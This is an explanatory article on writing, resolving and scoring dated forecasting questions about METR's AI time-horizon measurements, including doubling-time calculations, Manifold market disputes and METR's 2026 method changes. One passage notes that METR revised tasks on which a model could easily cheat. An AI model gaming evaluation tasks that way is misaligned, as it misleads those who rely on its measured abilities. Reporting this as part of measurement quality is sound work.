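# Scoring and revising personal probabilities on dated questions about AI progress

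## What is a dated AI forecasting question, and what does a probability on it claim?

A dated forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and an agreed way of finding out the answer. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) use such questions to state how probable they think it is that some measured ability will pass a given level by a given day. On that day, somebody looks up the measurement and scores the forecast.

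One such question, which has been open for the whole of 2026, is how long the longest METR time horizon will be at the end of the year. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The success rate is 50% unless another is given, so a model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

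People have been betting play money on the answer on the website Manifold, where *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* divides the question into eighteen thresholds, from "over 6 hours" to "over 50 hours". At the start of February 2026, when the record was about five hours, traders' bets put the chance of passing 16 hours by the end of the year at 71%, 20 hours at 53%, 24 hours at 34% and 50 hours at 5%. On 20 November, with six weeks of the year left, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

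A credence is the probability a person gives to a statement, from 0 to 1; someone who thinks "over 24 hours" has a 34% chance holds a credence of 0.34. A market price combines many people's bets, but it can stand in for a crowd's credence. Resolution is the official settling of a question as YES, NO, a number, or annulled. An annulled question is closed without an answer, and no forecast on it counts. The resolution criteria are the written rules for settling the question, including the source, date and judge. On the Manifold page, the source is METR, the date is the end of 2026, and the quantity is the longest 50% time horizon "for any AI system".

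The meaning of a stated probability depends on whether the question can be annulled. A commenter on the Manifold page took a rough poll of METR staff, a dozen people at most. On average they gave 68% to a horizon over 16 hours and 29% to one over 32 hours, on condition that METR was still publishing a comparable figure by then. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would resolve unambiguously. Multiplying 0.29 by 0.60 gives a chance of roughly 17% that METR publishes such a figure and that it exceeds 32 hours. A forecaster with this opinion should enter 29% if a missing figure annuls the question, because only the cases with a figure get a score, and 17% if a missing figure means NO.

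### Where scored forecasts come from

Scoring of this kind began with weather forecasts. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed scoring forecasts such as a 30% chance of rain by the squared gap between the probability and what happened. The method suits weather because forecasters can check their predictions every day. The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied it to politics and world affairs, where outcomes take longer to learn and pundits had rarely tracked their accuracy. He followed experts' predictions for about two decades, then co-led a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The team called its best performers "superforecasters". Public platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold opened the practice to anyone online. Yearly surveys about AI are newer. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments,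 collected forecasts for 2025, and about half of that survey dealt with benchmarks (standard tests) related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 25 January 2026 as the deadline for entries to the next edition.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.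 According to the first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR recorded the screens of people doing the longer tasks and paid them bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives partial scores, an attempt succeeds when its score reaches a threshold chosen to represent human performance.

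The last step relates success to length. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task and t is the time the task takes a person. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h, the time horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, read from the same curve, is much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

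A two-hour horizon describes how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's results on individual tasks of similar length can differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are also closer to new contractors than to people who know the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers.

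The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks, which is where the 2026 question lies. After METR enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A question about "over 10 hours" resolves on the 12-hour estimate, even though the interval includes values well below 10.

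### Doubling time

Measuring one model after another gives a series of horizons over time, and forecasters usually sum up its growth as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. To estimate it, they plot the natural logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. If the line has a given slope per month, the doubling time d in months is

d = ln 2 / slope

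and a quantity that starts at x(0) and keeps to the line will after T months have reached

x(T) = x(0) · 2^(T/d)

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is growth of about a third of a percent a day, or a factor of 3.4 a year.

METR first reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which held the record at the start of 2026. If the horizon doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year, to a little over 19 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold, to about 38.5 hours. Much of the disagreement about the end of 2026 is about which of these two rates is more believable.

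The formula treats every doubling of the time horizon as alike, but some doublings are harder for AI models than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rises almost linearly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time describes the record so far, and a forecaster who extends it is assuming that it will continue.

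### Three kinds of question

Questions about the same progress can take different forms. A threshold question asks whether a quantity will reach a stated level by a stated date, and resolves YES or NO. Each line of the Manifold ladder is a threshold question, and so is Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*. That question follows Metaculus's resolution, which is YES if METR estimates during 2026 that some model has a horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability.

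In a growth-rate question, the forecaster judges how fast a quantity rises over a period. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from the AI Digest survey and offers ten ranges, from under three months to over seven. A forecaster divides a total probability of 1 among them. The answer comes from a line fitted through the record-setting models, those whose measured horizon was the longest of any released up to that date, so two years that end at the same horizon can give quite different doubling times. One Manifold trader contrasted a year in which the record stays at 5 hours until September and then jumps to 20 in December with a year in which it climbs steadily from 5 to 20.

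A numerical estimate is a forecast of the value itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has an example from spring 2026. Asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year, the median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Such an estimate is far more useful with a range, because it can then be compared with other forecasts at more than one threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a range for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 in a January forecast, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. These figures imply probabilities of 80% for over 15 hours, 50% for over 24 and 20% for over 40. Manifold's traders gave lower probabilities in early February: 34%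 for over 24 hours and 14% for over 40.

Measurement error also affects each kind differently. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any one model, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all the models' horizons together. A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It varied how METR's human times enter the calculation, and doubling times never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast of "over 24 hours" therefore depends on the horizon, which is less certain than the slope.

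### What one answer can show

A credence on any of these questions is about whatever the resolution criteria specify, here a figure that METR publishes. It may not reflect what the forecaster believes about AI. In March, Cotra guessed that agents' true horizon on the kind of tasks METR uses would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. Someone who shares that guess could consistently hold a low credence that METR will publish a figure over 50 hours.

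If "over 24 hours" resolves YES, that result will be consistent with the traders' 34%, which gave YES about a one-in-three chance. A credence of 0.3 is likewise consistent with either answer to its question. A single answer can refute a forecaster only if they said 0 or 1.

A single answer still carries some evidence. If one forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 and another gives 0.6, a YES is twice as probable on the second forecaster's view, so it should shift an observer's opinion towards the second by a factor of two. A NO favours the first by 0.7 to 0.4, a factor of 1.75. A difference in the two forecasters' earlier records could easily outweigh either of these modest shifts.

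This is why scoring a forecast and judging a forecaster are separate jobs. A scoring rule takes the credence and the outcome and returns a number, and after a YES any sensible rule gives 0.6 a better mark than 0.3. Yet if events of this sort happen 30% of the time, the forecaster who says 0.3 has the best credence available and will still get the worse mark on three questions out of ten. Judging that forecaster takes many questions. If ten unrelated statements each had a 30% chance, six or more would come true only about one time in twenty, so that result would be a fair reason to doubt the credences. This reasoning requires the statements to be unrelated, and Manifold's eighteen thresholds are not. One published number from METR settles them all, so a trader who misjudged the pace of AI in 2026 will have misjudged many of them at once.

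## How should a question with a threshold or a doubling time be written?

A forecasting question is well written if two well-informed people cannot argue about its answer afterwards. Decision analysts check for this with the clairvoyance test, which Ronald Howard described in *Decision Analysis* (1988). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper and instrument reading, and in later teaching he added that this person has no judgment. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any part of it means.

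The test is hard because it leaves no room for judgment. A clairvoyant who knows every benchmark result of 2026 still cannot answer "Will AI make a big leap in 2026?", because somebody has to decide what counts as big. "Will METR's time horizon pass 24 hours in 2026?" sounds much more exact but also fails. It doesn't specify whether to use the horizon METR publishes at 50% success or the one at 80%, which date applies if METR measures a model in January that was released in December, or whether a model that only its developer can use would count.

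Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require authors to apply the test to their drafts. They list "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a failure because it gives no way to tell one kind of AI goal from another. They suggest replacing such a question with several narrower ones. For example, an author can replace a question about whether the United States will decline as a world power with one about whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies and another about whether the dollar will lose first place among reserve currencies.

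Narrow questions gain rigor but lose relevance, a trade-off Tetlock (2015) described in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable. A tournament can ask about Spanish bond yields, but people may dismiss the answer as unimportant. Tetlock proposed clusters of narrow questions, each of which bears a little on the large one. Margaret Levi, an audience member, objected that a handful of separate events might not add up to the thing people care about. Tetlock accepted this and claimed only that the answers would shift a debate toward one side. A METR threshold is similarly rigorous but covers only a small part of what people mean by AI progress, which is one reason the AI Digest survey also includes questions on revenues and public opinion.

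A question can also pass the test and still be a poor one. One Manifold page about AI in 2026 lists both the statement that the METR time horizon will exceed 40 hours and the statement "I will think that METR time horizon continues to be an important benchmark". The second passes because the clairvoyant could look up what the page's creator ends up thinking, but it is a poor question because everyone else has to forecast one person's opinion.

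### The parts of a complete question

A question should first specify the number that will decide it. For a time horizon, it should give the success rate and say which of METR's figures counts, because METR could publish separate results for different sets of tasks. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* (2025) specified the figure for the most comprehensive set of tasks, while Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) specified METR's "headline" result. If the answers are ranges, the question should also say which range includes each boundary. A trader on the February market asked whether exactly six hours would count as "4 to 6 hours". It would not, because each range included its lower end and excluded its upper end.

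People should also disagree about whether the threshold will be reached. Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* gives a deliberately useless example, whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020. The lowest threshold in Manifold's market for 2026, "over 6 hours", was nearly as useless by early February, when traders put it at 98%. An author who doesn't know which threshold people will disagree about can offer many, as that market's creator did.

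Questions also differ in which AI systems they count. The ladder covers "any AI system". The AI Digest survey, whose terms Manifold copied for its doubling-time market, excludes systems with an unfair advantage over the people METR timed. For example, a system doesn't count if it produces many answers and a program picks out the correct one, because the human engineers had no such program. It also doesn't count if its computing power costs more than a human's wages for the same work.

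This last condition, a limit on the model's computing cost, needs its own procedure because a model rarely solves every task. The resolver ranks the tasks by what a human would cost and adds up the cheapest ones, counting as many as the model solved. For each task the model failed, the resolver then adds the cost of the most expensive task in that group. Suppose there are ten tasks with human costs of $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and a model solves six. The six cheapest cost $210, and the four failures add $60 each, so the model's computing bill must not exceed $450.

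Neither set of terms deals directly with models that the public cannot use. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May 2026, so an author who writes "released" should specify whether a preview counts as a release.

The same episode is a reason to write down the record on the day a question opens. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Mythos preview raised it to 3 hours 6 minutes three days before the survey closed on 11 May. Someone who answered "3.5 hours by the end of the year" in April was predicting that the record would more than double, while someone who gave the same answer on 10 May was predicting almost no progress.

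A question that names a source could be about the source's figure or about the true answer. Under the Metaculus checklist for approving questions, it is about the true answer, and the source is only a means of finding it, unless the question's author stresses otherwise. For time horizons, the author should usually stress that the question is about the source's figure, since a horizon is defined only for a particular set of tasks and a particular method.

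Relying on a named source can give a question the wrong answer. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with the US Department of Defense as the source. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined on national security grounds to confirm the details the contract required, so the contract resolved NO. Gil calls such a question misaligned because its wording is clear but doesn't match its intention. A question about METR's figures carries the same risk if a model is plainly good enough but METR never measures it.

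Dates need a time zone. The AI Futures Project announced that the 2026 survey would close at the end of 25 January "anywhere on Earth", which by convention means UTC−12, the last time zone to finish the day. One reader took it to mean UTC+12, and another offered UTC+14, 26 hours from the usual meaning. The difference hardly matters for a survey deadline, but it could change how a forecasting question resolves, because AI companies do release models on the last days of a period.

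METR needs time to test a model, so every question involves two dates, the last day a model can be released and the last day METR can report on it. The February market set these separately, covering models released by 28 February 2026 and using the highest figure METR had reported by 30 April. The August market also allowed two months for measurement. In the AI Digest survey, a model released in 2026 but measured later counts at the resolver's discretion, provided the delay gave it no unfair advantage, such as a scaffold that did not exist in 2026. The Manifold ladder gives only one date, "by the end of 2026", so whether it counts a model released in December and measured in January depends on whether that date applies to the release or the measurement.

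Metaculus has its own staff resolve questions and does not let question writers appoint themselves. For Manifold's copy of the survey question, the judge is Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who also decided resolutions for the 2025 survey and for that reason stayed anonymous on its leaderboard. Gil points out that giving a judge wide discretion burdens forecasters, who must predict the judge's decision as well as the event. But a trusted judge can also rescue a question whose wording turns out to be flawed. I would not leave a judge to decide anything that a sentence in the criteria could settle.

 

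The last part is a fallback, such as a successor measure or annulment, in case METR stops publishing or changes its tasks. Question writers cannot foresee everything. One item on Manifold's page of AI predictions for 2026 concerned a stock-market listing of the AI company xAI. xAI then merged with SpaceX, and a trader had to ask whether a SpaceX listing would count. The creator decided that it would.

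### A doubling time needs a recipe

The doubling time of METR's time horizons depends on which models are included. *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's older estimate of 7 months with the 3 to 5 months that METR thought possible for progress since 2024, based on six data points. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives about 4 months for a line fitted to METR's updated data. A question about the doubling time in 2026 therefore has to specify how that figure will be calculated and from which models.

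The AI Digest survey has one, which a trader quoted in the comments on Manifold. It uses only record-setting models. Each time one comes out, the resolver takes all the record-setting models of the 12 months ending on that day and fits a line to the logarithms of their horizons by ordinary least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. With t for a model's release date, y for the natural logarithm of its horizon, and bars for averages, the slope is

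slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope, converted from days to months. The answer for 31 December 2026 comes from the last record-setting release up to that date.

An illustration with invented records shows how much depends on the window:

| Month of release | Record (hours) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.609 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.485 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.708 |
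| 9 | 18 | 2.890 |
| 12 | 20 | 2.996 |

The average month is 6, so the bottom of the fraction is 36 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 36 = 90. The top is 9.53, so the slope is 9.53 / 90, or about 0.106 a month. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.106, or about 6.5 months.

The first and last records alone give a doubling time of 6 months, because the record rose fourfold, or two doublings, in 12 months. The fitted line is flatter because most of the growth came in the first quarter. If the record had risen by the same percentage every quarter, through about 7.1, 10 and 14.1 hours, both methods would have given 6 months.

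If the last model came out a day later, the 5-hour model would fall outside the 12 months, and the line would run through the remaining four points. Its slope would be 0.057 a month, which gives a doubling time of about 12 months. Progress would appear to be half as fast, even though the horizons are unchanged. On Manifold's market, the three answers of 6, 6.5 and 12 months would fall in three different ranges. Even the original dates are ambiguous, because "the preceding 12 months" could include or exclude a model released exactly 12 months earlier.

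The moving window could also have made the question about 2026 depend almost entirely on progress made in 2025. If METR had published nothing after its measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, the question would have resolved on the seven record-setting models from the year before that release. A trader calculated that this would have given a doubling time of 3.7 months.

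A stall at the end of the year also doesn't change the calculated doubling time. Suppose the only records in the window are 5, 10 and 20 hours at months 0, 3 and 6, and no model beats 20 hours in the following six months. The rule still gives a doubling time of 3 months at the end of the year, although a fourfold rise over the full 12 months is one doubling every 6 months. Because the calculation uses only records, the slope can never be zero or negative, however long progress stops.

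The survey's rule is still defensible, because a line through several models is less affected by one lucky measurement than a comparison of two. But the criteria have to specify the first and last day of the window, whether a model on the boundary is included, whether the record already standing at the start counts as a point, and which edition of METR's figures the resolver uses. One trader noted that METR's revised method had raised the horizons of late 2025, and that a higher starting point makes the 2026 doubling time look longer.

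### Shared definitions and fine print

The criteria for Manifold's market referred traders to a section of the survey instead of stating the recipe, and several evidently traded without it. One asked how to find the doubling time for a year that ended with a horizon of 19 to 24 hours. Another suggested that the quickest estimate was to divide the final horizon by the current record of 4 hours 49 minutes and use a logarithm to convert the ratio to a doubling time. This is the endpoint method, which gives the wrong range in the illustration above.

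The Metaculus checklist advises against defining a question by linking to another one, even to save space, because a link hides complications that forecasters would notice if they had to read the terms again. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to the company's forecasting software, tells users to copy a market's criteria word for word, since a summary tends to leave out the edge cases that decide close cases.

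Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was a public list of definitions for terms that recur in AI questions. An author would write a short question and tag it with the dictionary's version number, so later improvements to a definition wouldn't change old questions. This saves a lot of work for someone writing fifty questions about benchmarks. But some forecasters will never look up the definitions, so any definition that could change the answer belongs in the question itself.

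Parallel's list of common failures is also useful for writing questions about growth rates. One failure is the trivial pathway, in which something uninteresting decides the answer. The example is whether the computing power used in the largest AI training run would grow less than 32-fold over some two-year interval before 2024. Growing 32-fold takes five doublings, so the question is whether the doubling time would rise above 4.8 months. A forecaster could answer it by studying how often companies attempt very large training runs and learn little about what drives the trend.

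### Thresholds and growth rates overlap

If the starting record and the dates are fixed, a threshold is a growth rate in other units. Solving the growth formula for the doubling time gives, for a rise from a horizon H₀ to a horizon H₁ in T months,

d = T · ln 2 / ln(H₁ / H₀)

The creator of the Manifold market on August 2026 did this conversion for traders. Starting from GPT-5's 2.28 hours in early August 2025, reaching 8 hours by the end of August 2026 corresponds to a doubling time of about 7 months. The doubling time is about 5.3 months for 12 hours, 4.5 months for 16 hours and 3.7 months for 24 hours.

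Traders can use the conversion to check one credence against another. On the doubling-time market, one trader offered to bet on "under 3 months" at 7%. Another worked out that this meant four doublings in 2026, or roughly 80 hours by the end of the year, and took the other side. A third first calculated that a three-month doubling time required about 43 hours by late November, which is one doubling too few, then corrected this to 85. The third trader also posted a link to the ladder of thresholds as an "arbitrage opportunity", meaning that the prices on the two markets were inconsistent.

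A question that requires both a threshold and a growth rate is much closer to one bet than to two. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to "at least 20 hours" and 0.5 to "a doubling time of 6 months or less". Most ways of reaching 20 hours involve fast growth. If the growth condition holds in nine out of ten of the cases where the threshold is met, the chance of both is 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the two were independent. In general, if two statements have probabilities p and q, the chance that both are true is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1.

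The overlap is incomplete because the fitted line can fail the growth condition even when the final value meets the threshold. In the earlier illustration, the record reaches 20 hours, but the fitted doubling time is 6.5 months, so the combined question resolves NO. Conversely, a record that climbed from 2.28 hours to 16 in exactly a year would have an endpoint doubling time of 4.3 months but miss the threshold. Adding a growth condition to a threshold mostly creates disputes about method. Two separate questions are better, as long as nobody treats the two answers as independent evidence about a forecaster.

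A question about a single doubling neatly combines a threshold and a doubling time. Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* (2025) has a starting date of 24 February 2025, a starting horizon of 40 minutes and a target of 80 minutes. The first eligible model had to be publicly available within 212 days, with another 30 days for someone to measure it. The model's release date counted, not the date of METR's report.

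The question's weak point was its starting horizon. The creator first used the 59 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the actual record holder. After a trader objected that this model was well above the trend, the creator switched to the trend line's value for the same day, 40 minutes, which lowered the target from 118 minutes to 80. OpenAI's o3, which came out in April with a horizon that one trader put at about 100 minutes, met the new target but not the old one. Another trader protested that the interesting question was whether a model twice as good as Claude would appear. Both baselines are reasonable, but they make different questions, and the creator switched after people had begun to bet. The deadline was also off by a day, because the criteria required "less than 212 days" but explained this as "by 24th September 2025", which is day 212.

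### "At least a 4 month period"

A question with no rule for calculating the answer causes far more trouble. One example is Manifold's 2025 question "Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time for at least ..." The original description said that the doubling time had fallen from 7 months to about 4, and that people disagreed about whether it would go back, but it gave no method of calculation. Traders asked whether the 50% or the 80% horizon counted, what calculation the creator would do, and whether the market could resolve early. The title was also missing a word, which one trader asked about.

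Traders in the same market interpreted its question differently. One compared successive records. The horizon grew about 0.35% a day from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of 6.5 months, so this trader expected the market to resolve YES at once. A second trader thought that any model that doubled a record less than six months old restarted a four-month clock. By this trader's count, o3 had done so in April, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August, so the answer was still open, and a model with a horizon of 220 minutes before 7 December would keep it at NO. This count depended on which edition of METR's figures was used, because Grok 4's 110 minutes is not quite double the 59 minutes that METR first reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

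On 30 November, a month before the deadline, the creator settled on the 50% horizon and a six-month lookback, and apologized for not having specified the mathematics. The market would resolve YES if, for four consecutive months, no model came out that doubled the record of six months earlier. Manifold traders put the chance at 84% before the clarification and 18% after it. New models had also come out in November, so the clarification may not explain the whole fall. But it could plausibly have moved the price by dozens of percentage points, which shows that the earlier price did not estimate the probability of a single, well-defined event.

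One trader noticed that the clarified rule is unclear about months with no new record. Suppose, for illustration, that one record-setting model comes out every five months, each with twice the horizon of the last. The doubling time is five months, so the answer should be NO. But on a literal reading the answer is YES, because no model doubles the record in the four months between releases. If the judge instead compares the standing record each month with the record six months before, it has always at least doubled, and the answer is NO. The literal reading makes the answer depend on how often companies release models, which is Parallel's trivial pathway again.

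The phrase "at least a 4 month period" can also make a question resolve YES by chance. A year contains many overlapping four-month periods, and one slow period is enough for YES. Each period contains only a few models, whose measured horizons are noisy, so an apparent slowdown can easily turn up in some period even if the underlying trend hasn't changed. This is less likely if the question asks about one fixed period.

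Vague wording sometimes does no harm. Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* asked whether AI would go from over 50% success on "15-60 minute tasks" to over 50% on "1-4 hour tasks" in less than a year. METR's results did not come in those ranges, so the creator, who had promised not to bet, used the geometric mean of each range, 30 minutes and 2 hours. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 29 minutes in October 2024, which the creator accepted as close enough, and GPT-5 passed 2 hours in August 2025, so the market resolved YES. Requiring the full 30 minutes would have moved the start date later and shortened the gap, so the result would have been the same. Progress was fast enough that the choice of method hardly mattered, but a question writer cannot count on that in advance.

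### A vague question rewritten

"Will AI agents be able to do a full day's work by the end of 2026?" is the kind of question people actually want answered. The clairvoyant would ask which agents, what work, how reliably, and whether a day means 8 hours or 24. Here is one way in which an author could have rewritten it on 1 January 2026:

> **Will METR estimate a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for an AI model released in 2026?** This question resolves YES if, at 23:59 UTC on 28 February 2027, METR's website shows a point estimate of 24 hours or more for the 50% time horizon of an eligible model. The judge annuls the question if METR shows no such estimate and no estimate at all for eligible models released after 30 June 2026. Otherwise it resolves NO. A model is eligible if members of the public could first use it, free or for payment, in 2026 (UTC). Access for invited testers does not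 count. If METR shows several estimates for one model, the estimate from the largest set of tasks counts. Confidence intervals are ignored, but if METR gives only a lower bound, the bound counts as the estimate. If METR changes its tasks, its new estimates count as long as METR presents them as a continuation of the same measure. The platform's staff judge the question and may not forecast on it. When the question opens, the record is 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

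Several of these choices could reasonably have been made differently. Someone who cares about what AI companies have in their laboratories would include models that only invited testers can use. Treating a lower bound as the estimate makes YES a little harder to reach, because METR might report "at least 16 hours" for a model whose true horizon is 30 hours. The rewritten question also replaces a day's work with software tasks that take a skilled person 24 working hours, or three ordinary working days, at a success rate that few employers would accept. An author who wants to get closer to the original could add a second question with a threshold of 8 hours at 80% success.

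To ask about the growth rate as well, the author can keep the rules on eligible models, sources and judges, and replace the rest:

> **What will be the doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026?** The data points are Claude Opus 4.5 and every eligible model with a longer horizon than any model released before it. The highest of these horizons also counts as a data point on 31 December 2026. The judge uses the horizons on METR's website at 23:59 UTC on 28 February 2027 and fits a line by ordinary least squares to their natural logarithms against the date in days. The doubling time in months is ln 2 divided by the slope, then divided by 30.44. If no eligible model has set a record, the answer is "over 7 months".

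The fixed starting point keeps the first record in the calculation even if a release is delayed by a day. The extra point on 31 December ensures that a stall after the last record lengthens the calculated doubling time. In the earlier illustration, where the record reached 20 hours at month 6 and then stopped rising, the extra point changes the doubling time from 3 months to about 6.2.

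## What if the measurement changes before the question resolves?

METR changed its measure three times in the year these forecasts cover. It enlarged the task set in January 2026, corrected a mistake in its calculations in March and introduced much harder tasks in November. People who forecast on 1 January were predicting a number that METR would calculate with a method they had not yet seen.

### The editions of METR's time horizon

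The original edition, which METR now calls Time Horizon 1.0, used 170 tasks. Most took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the set was running out of tasks that could challenge the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the replacement, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

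METR remeasured only 14 of the original 33 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, so the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured since 2024. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better test.

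Mixing figures from the two editions produces a meaningless growth factor. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.1 in the old edition and 1.5 in the new one. With GPT-5's old figure and Claude Opus 4.5's new one, the factor is 2.3, which is higher than in either edition. A modest change to the starting figure can also change the answer to a question about growth. If the record reaches 20 hours after exactly a year, the endpoint doubling time is 5.8 months from a start of 289 minutes and 6.3 months from a start of 320 minutes. A question on whether the doubling time is 6 months or less would then resolve yes with the first start and no with the second.

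In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, and on 3 March it cut the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes without running new tests. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the program fitting each model's success curve had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the longest ones, where there are few tasks to constrain it. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. The same mistake generally made 80% horizons too short, so the correction generally lengthened them.

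Suppose someone had asked whether METR would report a horizon over 14 hours by the end of April. METR reported one, then withdrew it. The answer is YES if the question counts any figure METR has published, and NO if it counts only the figure on METR's website on the closing day. Manifold's February market used the highest figure METR had reported by 30 April, wording that could mean either.

On 8 May METR added the Mythos preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The series then paused. In August METR's page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers there not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. The data that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed for their October paper ended with the Mythos preview.

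On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published the next results. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure covers only tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also tried the models on work that takes judgment. In one task the models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who graded the designs found none of them useful.

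| Published | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Doubling time of about 7 months since 2019 | Time Horizon 1.0, 170 tasks |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: 4 h 49 min | Time Horizon 1.0 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 h 20 min; doubling time of 131 days since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 14 h 30 min | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 11 h 59 min | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected |
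| May 2026 | Mythos preview: 3 h 6 min at 80% success | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected |
| November 2026 | Best public models: up to 27 h; doubling time of 3.6 months | November update, with harder tasks |

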